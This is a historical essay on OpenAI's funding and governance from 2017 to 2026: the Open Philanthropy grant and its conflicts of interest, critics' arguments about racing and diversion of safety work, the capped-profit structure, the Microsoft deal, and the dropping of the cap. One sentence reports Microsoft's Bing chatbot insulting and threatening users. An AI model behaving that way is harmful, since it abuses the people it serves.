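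Karnofsky explained the grant's appeal in an interview published the following February by 80,000 Hours (2018), a careers-advice group for effective altruists. He said jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were among the most desirable in the field, so how those labs treated safety would affect whether young researchers saw it as a real career. Governments would also turn to the leading labs for advice if transformative AI seemed close. Most such labs belonged to large companies and gave a philanthropist few ways to get involved, but OpenAI was a nonprofit, and Karnofsky said, "We jumped at the opportunity."

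Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised by the size of the grant. Its main justification was that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would fairly likely be an extraordinarily important organisation, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI arriving that soon at 10% or more. He was content with those odds because he thought a funder should accept many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

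Open Philanthropy wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's founding emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and it listed Alexander's essay against open AI among its sources. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements, because OpenAI had published material that allowed for secrecy, but it expected new ones. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research, which at an AI lab may well be capabilities research.

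After three years, Open Philanthropy would decide whether to renew the grant by asking if OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or if the partnership was tangibly helping it become one. That wording allows for the possibility that OpenAI was not one yet.

### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the grant page before Open Philanthropy published it.

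The ties were relevant to the decision itself. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. They were well placed to judge and may have been right, but an outsider could not tell how far their views reflected their expertise rather than their interest in OpenAI.

Sarah Constantin commented under Hoffman's post that the grant looked like nepotism from the outside. She later explained that she saw nothing wrong with finding candidates through friends as long as an impersonal test followed, just as an employer might offer a friend an interview but not the job itself. She found no such test here, since Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of the people and organisations working on AI safety. To her, it seemed to have chosen the best partner for itself rather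 than the most effective group. She argued that a funder that works this way will struggle to show the public that its spending does any good, because all of its influence happens in private.

A commenter writing as Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with Dario Amodei, replied that the other major labs were companies or government bodies and could not take donations. She also thought that grants were meant to bring about as much change as possible, not to serve as prizes in a fair competition. Hoffman said he agreed with both of them. He noted that the much smaller MIRI grant had involved just as many conflicts of interest, and said he was more worried about a strategy of giving "lots of money to whoever has the most".

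Constantin's complaint about accountability seems better founded than the one about nepotism. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy did not try to explain all the reasoning behind each grant, because the most useful information often came from people who would share it only with someone they trusted. He also worried that people who hope for money rarely criticise a funder directly. Housemates might well be franker, but it is hard for outsiders to check what they say.

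### Hoffman's argument

Hoffman's post had drawn replies by 3 April 2017. He argued that if people can do anything now about the risks of superintelligent AI, then OpenAI makes humanity less safe. He considered both the case where the kind of work OpenAI and DeepMind were doing leads toward superintelligence and the case where it does not.

Suppose first that it does. DeepMind had held a comfortable lead, which gave it time to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous. OpenAI was now a credible close competitor. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so if one fears that its rival will release something unsafe, it may skip precautions to get there first. The rival notices the hurry and rushes out its own system, which it believes is probably safe. In a hard takeoff, neither gets a second chance. Publishing OpenAI's results would also help more competitors catch up, including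 some who cared less about safety.

Hoffman thought it more likely that the labs' work had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, it would not lead to a race to superintelligence, but OpenAI would still present short-run capabilities research as a route to safe superintelligence. Donors, researchers and the public would come to think of this research as AI safety. Groups such as MIRI and FHI, which worked on the long-run problem, would find it harder to raise money and recruit, and Karnofsky would spend time on OpenAI that he could have given to them.

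The first branch is the racing charge and the second is the diversion charge, but Hoffman did not accuse anyone of bad faith in either. He wrote that people trying to do good had founded OpenAI, that many of its staff were genuinely concerned about safety, and that Christiano, a former housemate of his, was one of the most careful thinkers he knew on the subject. He even thought sharing weak AI freely was very good for the world. But he was puzzled by how money from people worried about AI had gone to "the thing most likely to make that exact problem worse". He also warned that his opinion might change a lot as he learned more.

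Hoffman's two cases cover every possibility, since OpenAI's work either leads toward superintelligence or doesn't. But the conclusion follows only if OpenAI does more harm than good in both cases, and Hoffman mostly listed harms. If OpenAI's methods do lead to superintelligence, then it also matters to research how to make them safe and to have cautious people among the leading developers. If the methods don't lead there, the harm depends on where the money and talent would otherwise have gone.

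If OpenAI does good in one scenario and harm in another, its expected effect depends on how likely and how large each is. Someone who gave the good scenario a 10% chance would break even on OpenAI if its net benefit there were nine times its net harm in the other. Open Philanthropy made roughly this kind of bet. It too thought the important scenario was the less likely one, and it expected to do most of its good there, in the same circumstances in which Hoffman expected a race. So the two sides disagreed less about the odds than about whether one more lab, with Karnofsky on its board, would make that scenario better or worse.

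### Whether OpenAI started a race

The racing branch of Hoffman's argument depends on DeepMind being in the lead, and one commenter told him that this premise was wrong. The commenter said that Facebook's AI group, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all ran large research programmes older than OpenAI, and that no sensible definition of the leading group would include only OpenAI and DeepMind. Hoffman accepted that he might have been misled and that Demis Hassabis might just be "especially good at self-promotion", but pointed out that Open Philanthropy had picked the same two labs.

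This matters a good deal in the 2013 race model, where the danger depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If another company was already close behind DeepMind, a new lab further back did not narrow that gap. The objection is weaker for Google Brain, since Google also owned DeepMind and could in principle have told the two to cooperate.

Another reader, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was developing but thought DeepMind had done far more to cause it. Its program AlphaGo had beaten the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one and had then won sixty games in a row against professionals. Schreiber expected governments in Asia, where Go is much more culturally important, to respond with supercomputers and research money. Another commenter said that a Korean investment in AI had directly cited AlphaGo. If they were right, OpenAI was adding only a little to a race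 that was coming anyway, and Hoffman would have had to say how much harm that small addition could still do.

Christiano, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI, challenged a different assumption. He granted that adding a group generally makes coordination harder, but he thought it nearly as plausible that an additional group would help if its intentions were good enough. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, would really stay out because one more player makes things worse, and hope for the best. Christiano thought the real disagreement was whether OpenAI would be more committed to a good outcome than the existing labs.

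That is a fair description of the crux, and it also shows how much a reader must assume to accept the defence. A comfortable lead is worth protecting only if the leader would use it to work on safety, and Hoffman gave little reason to think that DeepMind would. In April 2017 nobody had much evidence about whether a newcomer's good intentions would survive competition, and its entry would improve matters only if they did.

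In June, OpenAI and DeepMind published joint research on training an AI from human judgements of its behaviour. Aceso Under Glass posted a link to it under Hoffman's article as an answer to the claim about an arms race. Open Philanthropy's Dewey called the collaboration really encouraging, since in theory the two labs could be seen as competitors for AGI. The collaboration is some evidence against the picture of two teams too suspicious to talk, but it came from the labs' safety researchers at a time when neither company was about to win the race. A lab delaying a valuable system because it trusted its rival to do the same would have been better evidence against Hoffman.

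The complaint about openness applies even if DeepMind had no lead, because publication helps everyone who is behind. Christiano thought this effect was small. He expected access to 2017 results to matter little compared with access to hardware and researchers for anyone trying to reach the frontier years later, and he thought a monopoly on AI had never been likely. He agreed that an unconditional promise to publish everything could become a problem, and he wished OpenAI had communicated differently.

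Another commenter reported that everyone close to OpenAI agreed it was open "in name only". Sutskever's private email of January 2016 shows that this was at least partly true. Hoffman answered that people should respond to a lab's public promises as they stand, whatever its secret plans. He thought something was badly wrong if a lab could promise to do what experts considered harmful and draw so few public complaints. When another reader pointed to the founders' statements that they would hold back dangerous work, Hoffman called the combination of those statements and the public promises "strategic ambiguity" and suggested that OpenAI might just be a bid for the "Good Guys AI" brand. He was now accusing OpenAI of misrepresentation, which his original post barely does.

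### Whether OpenAI drew resources away from alignment

Christiano began his answer on diversion by admitting that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time. This is unusually good evidence, because he was an OpenAI researcher defending the lab in public. It supports Hoffman's claim that the safety label covered mostly other work, though it does not show where the money would have gone instead.

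Hoffman suspected that long-run safety organisations would find it harder to raise funds, but Open Philanthropy's own grants did not bear this out at first. Its yearly support for MIRI rose to $1.25 million within months, and in his 2017 talk Dewey described a fairly recent large grant to an academic group in Montreal and plans for doctoral fellowships. Hoffman had written about the long run, and MIRI might have received a larger grant had OpenAI not existed. Still, if the OpenAI grant had been crowding out other safety funding, one would expect to see the effect first in Open Philanthropy's other grants.

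His point about the public image of AI safety is harder to test and seems to have worried people more. Constantin set it out at length. MIRI had long worked on how to guarantee the safety of a superintelligence that improves itself, which she expected to require entirely new fields of mathematics or computer science. Christiano worked on what he called prosaic AI, meaning systems built with roughly the existing machine-learning techniques. She didn't object to starting with the easier problem, but OpenAI was the biggest and most visible institution in the area, and she feared the grant would persuade technical people that the easier problem was the whole of AI safety. She called this idea "a *dangerously seductive meme*", since people who believed it could do important work without leaving an ordinary career in machine learning.

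Christiano replied that she had misunderstood his disagreement with MIRI. In his view, MIRI's researchers thought his approach could not work, not that his problem was too easy. He gave the approach about even odds of working. He wanted people to try the simpler approaches thoroughly before rallying everyone behind what he called "a crazy hard approach". Zvi Mowshowitz, another rationalist writer, thought Christiano's method was far easier but probably impossible. He doubted that anyone could use human feedback to constrain a powerful learning system while keeping it anywhere near fully useful.

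Much of the diversion charge therefore depended on whether AGI would need a different kind of safety work altogether, as MIRI believed. The question was unsettled, and Hoffman put the chance that MIRI was right at more than 50%. Someone who agreed with him would see a researcher's move from MIRI's problems to OpenAI's as a loss, while someone who agreed with Christiano would think it put a capable person on the problem most likely to matter. Machine learning has since gone much further toward general intelligence than Hoffman thought likely in 2017. That weakens his second branch and makes the racing branch, to which he gave less weight, the more important of the two.

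Karnofsky had also considered how a field can lose its reputation, but he drew the opposite lesson. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described research on the history of philanthropy that treated nanotechnology and, he believed, cryonics as cautionary examples. Their promoters had sought publicity without building strong ties to scientists, and it became nearly impossible to work on the topics in universities. He wanted AI alignment to avoid that, and a respected lab that took safety seriously was one way to do it. Several readers made much the same argument to Hoffman. Jeffrey Ladish wrote that MIRI and FHI could never earn the credibility with AI researchers that comes from making real advances in the field. Hoffman replied that some of those researchers would actually have to do safety research, rather than just use the term because it was prestigious.

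In his reply to Christiano, Hoffman described another way OpenAI could do harm, even if it turned out to be an unremarkable lab. Its main effect would then be "eating up unjustified buzz", which would slow down both AI and AI safety, but safety more, "because not all AI research institutions are safety-branded".

### The discussion on LessWrong

Hoffman also posted the article, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, on LessWrong, where most of the long discussion was about other subjects. In the first comment, a reader reported that a friend in a top machine-learning group was less worried about superintelligence than about "getting murdered by rationalists". An anonymous programmer then described receiving death threats from members of the site, others demanded names and evidence, and commenters argued about whether outsiders saw the community as uneducated cranks. Further down, readers debated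 whether morality is objective, whether military AI favours attack or defence, and whether anyone can build a nuclear reactor at home.

A few replies were relevant to OpenAI. One reader suspected that Musk's experience as an entrepreneur had given him the wrong instincts for AI safety, and that his high status made people uncomfortable saying so. Another, who had talked to OpenAI staff, believed that OpenAI's Gym and Universe, two free software toolkits for training AI agents, had probably "made the world slightly worse" by speeding up progress a little. This reader thought a better reputation might make up for the harm if OpenAI used it to spread concern about safety.

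One commenter in the thread pointed out that Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on how to fool neural networks, had left OpenAI for Google, and took this as a sign that OpenAI cared less about security research. Someone who had asked Goodfellow in person replied that he had moved for logistical reasons, because the colleagues he worked with every day were all at Google Brain.

Hoffman had claimed in the article that he had talked to many people concerned about AI risk and found nobody willing to say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI "as conceived was a good idea". This is the best sign from 2017 that doubts were more common in private than in print, although it comes from a critic describing his own acquaintances. OpenAI also had defenders in the comments, where Schreiber called it "a massive boon" and Ladish thought it wise to have a lab guided by people close to the safety field. Neither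 quite defended the original plan to spread AI as widely as possible.

### The price of the board seat

Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got its OpenAI board seat at a bargain, since $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had announced. Later in April, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the low price was the problem. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously approval. On this view, the leading funder of AI safety was vouching for OpenAI as a safety project by becoming a material supporter.

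Aceso Under Glass doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. She suggested, among other explanations, that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him a board seat for free, and charged for it only to make refusing other organisations easier. She also objected to assuming, without evidence, that support for one group was a slight to the rest. Hoffman replied that most of the alternatives people offered him required somebody to be misleading the public, and that he was considering only the reasons Open Philanthropy had given.

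He was thinking mainly of newcomers. He wrote that in a year, someone deciding where to give would see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and take that as an endorsement. If MIRI and other groups with the same funder had not spoken out about OpenAI's problems, the newcomer would take their silence as consensus. His forecast is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had evidence either way. Aceso Under Glass sympathised with those who had worried about AI early, suffered socially for it, and now saw the money go to more respectable latecomers. She added that their disappointment had almost nothing to do with whether the latecomers would do a better job.

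Another reader, whom Hoffman addressed as Kelsey, questioned the arithmetic. Donors had pledged a billion dollars, but OpenAI might have had far less in the bank. Later figures support her point. Musk, the best-known backer, gave about $38 million in all, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), so Open Philanthropy's grant was about four-fifths the size of his contribution. The grant was also roughly a fifth of the donations OpenAI has since reported for the nonprofit.

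The grant was therefore large for OpenAI, and Hoffman's inference from its being small fails. But he had already argued that if the donation materially enlarged OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he believed increased the danger, which was the objection in his first post. The grant's size makes the question of what OpenAI would have done without it more important than either side realised in 2017. OpenAI had existed for fifteen months before the grant, but without the $10 million a year it would have had to find other donors, look for investors sooner, or do less.

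### Later assessments

In early 2018 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he felt optimistic and believed OpenAI's leaders were "really, genuinely and thoroughly, passionately committed to safety", though they and Open Philanthropy had disagreed plenty about what that meant. Asked whether he had made a useful contribution, he declined to separate his actions from OpenAI's because he thought it inappropriate for a board member to discuss internal conversations. He said he wouldn't mind who deserved the credit if OpenAI turned out to be a good influence.

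His reticence is normal for a director, but it changed the test of the partnership's success. One question Open Philanthropy set itself in 2017 was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Karnofsky addressed only whether OpenAI was on track to do everything it could for AI safety, which could be true even if he had had no effect.

Karnofsky returned to the subject years later on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and a reader quoted his answer in July 2023 under the forum post *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023). He accepted part of the criticism about racing, saying that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall, a question he called "highly debatable". He said it had set some important precedents and was probably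 more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have taken its place. He considered the grant separately from OpenAI's record because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

The published transcript is garbled where he gives his overall verdict, so it is unclear whether he ranked the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones or only denied that it was among the worst. He was also judging his own decision. He gave no new evidence for his claim about the company that would have replaced OpenAI, and Christiano had made the same claim in 2017 about adding a well-intentioned group.

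Karnofsky may have changed several of OpenAI's decisions by serving on its board, but he did not name one in either interview. From the outside, the result looks much as Constantin predicted, in that the funder believes in benefits that nobody else can verify.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days and Toner lost her seat.

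## OpenAI's capped-profit company and the Microsoft investment, 2018–2020

In April 2018, a year after Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI published a short Charter that dealt with two of the early objections. The first was about openness. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Sutskever had privately told Musk much the same two years earlier, and Alexander had hoped for something like it.

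The second objection was about racing. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In the 2013 race model, a promise like this lowers risk by removing the runner-up. In the earlier example with full enmity, if the newcomer with a capability of 0.7 withdrew without helping the leader, the risk of disaster would still fall from 90% back to 70%.

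The difficulty is that OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was likely to succeed soon, and Hoffman had already argued that each team in a race trusts itself more than the others. The promise also covered only the last stage of development, although a close competitor may push others to hurry long before that.

The Charter also committed OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This commitment was always in force, unlike the promise to step aside, which depended on circumstances that might never arise.

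Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 18 April that much of the lab's research was about "pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities in specific areas" (Clark 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He called its investment in safety substantial. He listed safety research and policy work among its contributions, along with new algorithms, free software tools and a system that played the video game Dota 2.

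The testimony supports Hoffman's claim that the safety label covered a good deal of capabilities research, but it counts against the charge of misrepresentation, because Clark, OpenAI's spokesman, was telling Congress the same thing. He also urged the government to fund more doctoral students so that the United States would continue to "define the frontier of AI research and applications", and to measure AI progress more carefully so that officials could anticipate developments.

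### The staged release of GPT-2

The Charter's forecast about publishing came true in February 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a sentence or two for several believable paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. OpenAI released a small version first, then larger ones over the following months, and the complete model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

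The existential-risk community was fairly sympathetic to OpenAI's policy of restricting GPT-2's release. A reviewer who assessed AI alignment organisations for donors at the end of the year called the policy a noble attempt to start a conversation about when to publish, but doubted that GPT-2 could do much harm. When outsiders at least partly reproduced the model, researchers from OpenAI and MIRI persuaded them not to release their copy, even though MIRI had its differences with OpenAI.

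Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI wanted attention. Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, described their view in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020), a post he drafted in March 2019. He reported that they often respected OpenAI's research but accused OpenAI of exaggerating the importance of its results and of "media-trolling". Other critics appealed to computer security, where it is normal to publish a flaw after a delay. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe later argued that this practice may be a poor guide for AI, because engineers can usually fix a software flaw once they know about it but can't fix the public's willingness to believe convincing fake text.

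The two readings are compatible, since a lab can be cautious and also enjoy the publicity. The uneventful release in November suggests that the danger was smaller than many people had inferred from the announcement. The caution may still have been sincere, because nobody could have been sure in February that the system was fairly harmless, and practising restraint on such a system has some value.

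### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving. Its Dota work had used much more computing power than it expected, and OpenAI later said it had realised by early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars. In July 2017, Sutskever thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough.

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could raise money from investors and give employees a financial stake. Most of the staff, about 100 people, now worked for the partnership on capabilities, safety and policy. The nonprofit kept its educational programmes, and its board controlled the partnership.

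Several rules were meant to keep investors from taking over. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision about payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The board had three OpenAI employees and five outsiders. The outsiders included Karnofsky and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, whose charitable foundation had invested in the partnership.

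OpenAI called the arrangement a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap took effect.

| Total return on a $10 million stake | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
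|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The nonprofit would gain nothing from a first-round stake unless the company did about as well as the most successful start-ups. OpenAI replied that if it built AGI, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff, so nearly all of that value would go to the nonprofit.

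OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) also defended the cap as a safety measure. It argued that without a limit on returns, the company would have an incentive to capture ever more value and might deploy something catastrophically dangerous to do so. This argument works well for an investor who is already near the cap and has nothing to gain from taking another risk.

The argument that the cap discourages racing is much weaker for an investor who is far below the cap. Suppose that hurrying would raise the chance of a 100-fold return from 10% to 20%, and that the investor otherwise gets nothing. The expected payout on $10 million doubles from $100 million to $200 million. It would also double if the cap were 10-fold or 1,000-fold. The cap limits how much a winner can take, but the incentive to hurry in the race model depends on the gap between winning and losing, and a 100-fold return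 is far better than nothing. Protection against racing had to come mainly from the board, which could overrule the investors.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, and the companies would jointly develop supercomputing technology for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would also license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

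The companies did not disclose the exact terms. Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's chairman, told Fortune that Microsoft had a "significant but not majority" stake in the partnership (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet taken it up. Because Microsoft was not a first-round investor, the 100-fold cap did not apply to it, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. If that cap were 20-fold, Microsoft could take $20 billion before the nonprofit received any returns from Microsoft's stake.

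Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the billion dollars might arrive over a decade or more and would return to Microsoft as OpenAI bought computing power, according to The Next Web's *The AI community's reaction to Microsoft's $1bn investment in OpenAI is priceless*.

Brockman saw no conflict with OpenAI's founding principles. He told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and that it would refuse if a licence went against its mission. But OpenAI's plans had changed since March, when it wrote that it was concentrating on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to leave the question of how to earn a return until it had created safe AGI. By July it intended to earn money from its technology before then. It presented licensing as a way to avoid building its own products, which it thought would change its focus.

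The deal also affected the race between AI labs by giving OpenAI the means to keep up with Google and giving another of the world's largest companies a direct interest in OpenAI's success. In its press release, Microsoft (2019) promised both to "accelerate breakthroughs in AI" and, in Nadella's words, to keep safety "front and center". The first promise would have worried anyone who already thought OpenAI was fueling the race.

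### What the community wrote in 2019

Little public record of the community's reaction survives, and a good part of it is favourable. EdoArad (2019) started the Effective Altruism Forum thread on the Microsoft deal, *Microsoft invests 1b$ in OpenAI*, on the day of the announcement. It has two comments. The first commenter guessed that Microsoft would get much of its money back through Azure, and thought OpenAI was trying to give the appearance that the nonprofit board was still in charge and that the company still focused on AGI and safety.

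The second commenter was "certainly concerned" about whether OpenAI would still put as many resources into safety, and expected it to focus much more on commercial applications. The commenter thought this shift was fair and probably correct for a company with shareholders to repay. Both commenters recommended Brockman's answers to questions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The second noted his remark there that OpenAI might keep more of its technology private for commercial use, with only a faint possibility of publishing it later.

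The reviewer who had praised the GPT-2 release, writing for donors, mentioned the partnership and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in one neutral sentence. The reviewer concluded that OpenAI no longer needed small donations but could be an excellent place to work.

Irpan's post has the fullest account of the argument over the partnership. He found approval mostly among people who thought AGI had a serious chance (something like 5% or more) of arriving soon. They considered the for-profit company a necessary evil, because without it OpenAI could neither afford to build AGI nor have a say in policy. Current and former employees were cautiously supportive in public, though Irpan noted that people with other views had reasons to keep quiet. During the GPT-3 debate of 2020, Ben Pace of LessWrong praised the cap outright.

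The objections Irpan collected were about commercial pressure and trust. Critics felt betrayed that a nonprofit had become something close to an ordinary start-up. They asked what would prevent a second restructuring and whether the 100-fold cap might later become 1,000-fold. They also wondered whether the minority of directors with financial stakes could use their wealth to dominate the board.

Many of these critics did not think AGI was close. Irpan thought they understood OpenAI's argument but didn't think OpenAI believed it, and that they suspected the talk of AGI was a front for staying solvent. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, was also dismissive, telling Kahn that OpenAI was a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". The suspicion that OpenAI was insincere is a form of the misrepresentation charge, but it came largely from people who did not share the existential-risk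 community's fears. Someone who thought AGI might arrive within ten years had more reason to believe that OpenAI meant what it said.

Neither the two forum comments nor the objections in Irpan's post include the argument that more money for OpenAI would bring AGI sooner and leave less time for alignment, although Hoffman had made that case at length in 2017. Irpan came closest when he suggested that a lab founded on the belief that AGI may be near attracts people who expect it soon, and that these hires lead the lab to act on that belief, which attracts more people like them and puts off others. He thought the effect was weak, but if it is real, a lab could speed up over the years without anyone in it acting in bad faith.

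Some people may have kept their doubts private because the director of the community's largest AI safety funder sat on the board that controlled the company. But others may have said nothing because they approved or weren't interested, so silence isn't enough evidence to support later memories of widespread alarm in 2019.

Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, and later changed the date to 2035. He concluded that OpenAI would have needed the money if AGI came soon, and that otherwise some investors would lose their money and some interesting research would get done.

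### Karen Hao's report

In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published a report on OpenAI in MIT Technology Review. She had spent three days at its office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, many of whom insisted on anonymity. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) recounted her finding of a "misalignment" between what OpenAI professed in public and how it behaved in private. Hao wrote that fierce competitiveness and a growing need for money had weakened the company's commitment to transparency and collaboration, and that it was preoccupied with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff.

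The report is better evidence on the misrepresentation charge than anything outsiders had produced before, because much of it came from people who had worked at OpenAI. For the existential-risk community, the competitiveness it described was more worrying than the loss of openness. Alexander and Bostrom had argued that a lab close to powerful AI should probably share less, so the loss of openness was partly what they had asked for, but a lab that badly wants to win is less likely to stop and help a rival.

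Musk agreed with the criticism and called for transparency and regulation. He added that his confidence in Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director, "for safety is not high", according to Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*. Amodei left within a year and later helped found Anthropic. Musk's remark is hard to give much weight, because he gave no reasons for it and had left OpenAI's board two years earlier.

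*OpenAI Under Fire*, an item in the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported that critics called the profit cap a ploy to raise expectations. An investor told that returns will stop at 100 times the investment may well conclude that such returns are likely.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked how OpenAI or effective altruists in general would respond to Hao. One member accepted most of what OpenAI had done but objected to how it presented itself. They defended the decision to hold back GPT-2 but thought OpenAI had announced this in a way that made the model seem too dangerous and powerful to release, a poor way to become a trusted authority on AI safety. They found the announcement of the Microsoft investment even harder to excuse as publicity. They also said people would naturally expect a company called OpenAI to be open, since most would never hear that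 the Charter had changed the policy.

### Was Microsoft's later conduct predictable?

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which insulted and threatened some users. That May the researcher Andrew Critch, who had once worked at MIRI, published *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* on LessWrong. He thought OpenAI had reduced existential risk on balance, because its products had got the public talking about AI in concrete terms, and that it had behaved much as it said it would. He also liked OpenAI's Charter, which he thought put the company under great pressure from its staff and the public. But he called Microsoft's deployment of AI reckless, wanted regulators to bar it from training large models, and hoped that more responsible investors would "buy back" OpenAI.

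One commenter objected that Critch could not separate the two companies so neatly, because OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had enabled Microsoft to act as it did. The commenter thought this had been "pretty predictable", but allowed that Critch might have expected otherwise and that it is hard to say exactly what makes something predictable.

The 2019 documents support part of this. OpenAI had announced that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI, so anyone could have foreseen Microsoft products built on OpenAI's models. The second commenter in the 2019 forum thread had expected more commercial work and perhaps less safety. But neither commenter there predicted that Microsoft would rush out an unruly system, and the 2023 commenter did not cite an earlier prediction of their own. Brockman had also said that OpenAI could refuse a licence, which makes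 OpenAI more responsible for what Microsoft did with the technology.

Another commenter asked whether OpenAI had brought AGI closer at all, and compared two deliberately simple scenarios. In the first, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, whatever any lab does. A lab that spends heavily then produces intermediate systems sooner without changing when AGI arrives, which gives researchers something to study and the public some warning. In the second, AGI depends on a series of discoveries, and a lab that makes one of them early brings forward everything that follows.

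The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second picture, and guessed that without OpenAI a system like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later. They credited OpenAI for its Charter, its partly nonprofit structure and its promise to assist a rival, but noted that the promise left "a lot of wiggle-room" over which rivals counted as good. They ranked OpenAI at perhaps the 90th percentile of the companies that might have existed in its place, but judged that this did not make up for the lost years.

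Others questioned how much had been lost. The commenter who had raised the Microsoft partnership guessed that Google was only about six months from releasing similar products, but that estimate depends on OpenAI having already shown what large language models could do. Another reply was that most alignment research done before such models would have been a dead end, so extra years without them would have been worth little. Most of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 went on computing power, so whether it did harm depends on the same questions, which almost nobody in the community had asked at the time.

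### The end of the cap and the promise to assist

The cap fell at first, as OpenAI had forecast. Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* that Altman said in 2021 it was in "single digits" for new investors. But according to press reports from 2023, the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would pass 1,000-fold in under thirteen years, the change Irpan's critics had asked about.

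By 2025 the original cap was also close to taking effect. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* pointed out that, ignoring dilution by later investors, a valuation of $300 billion would already have put first-round investors at their limit if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019.

OpenAI replaced the profit cap with ordinary shares in October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* (2026). In *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), OpenAI said the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Under the plan described in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the cap in exchange for a large shareholding in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission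 statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

The exchange leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse off if OpenAI does spectacularly well. If it owned a quarter of the shares, it would receive $250 million of a $1 billion total return, compared with nothing in the earlier table, but only $2.5 billion of a $10 billion return, compared with $9 billion. OpenAI had the second case in mind in 2019 when it argued that most of the value would go to humanity.

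The promise to step aside lasted slightly longer, until April 2026, when OpenAI published new principles that omitted it, Euronews (2026) reported. Earlier that month, Altman had compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and written that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody would have the ring. He had given Steven Levy much the same answer in 2015.

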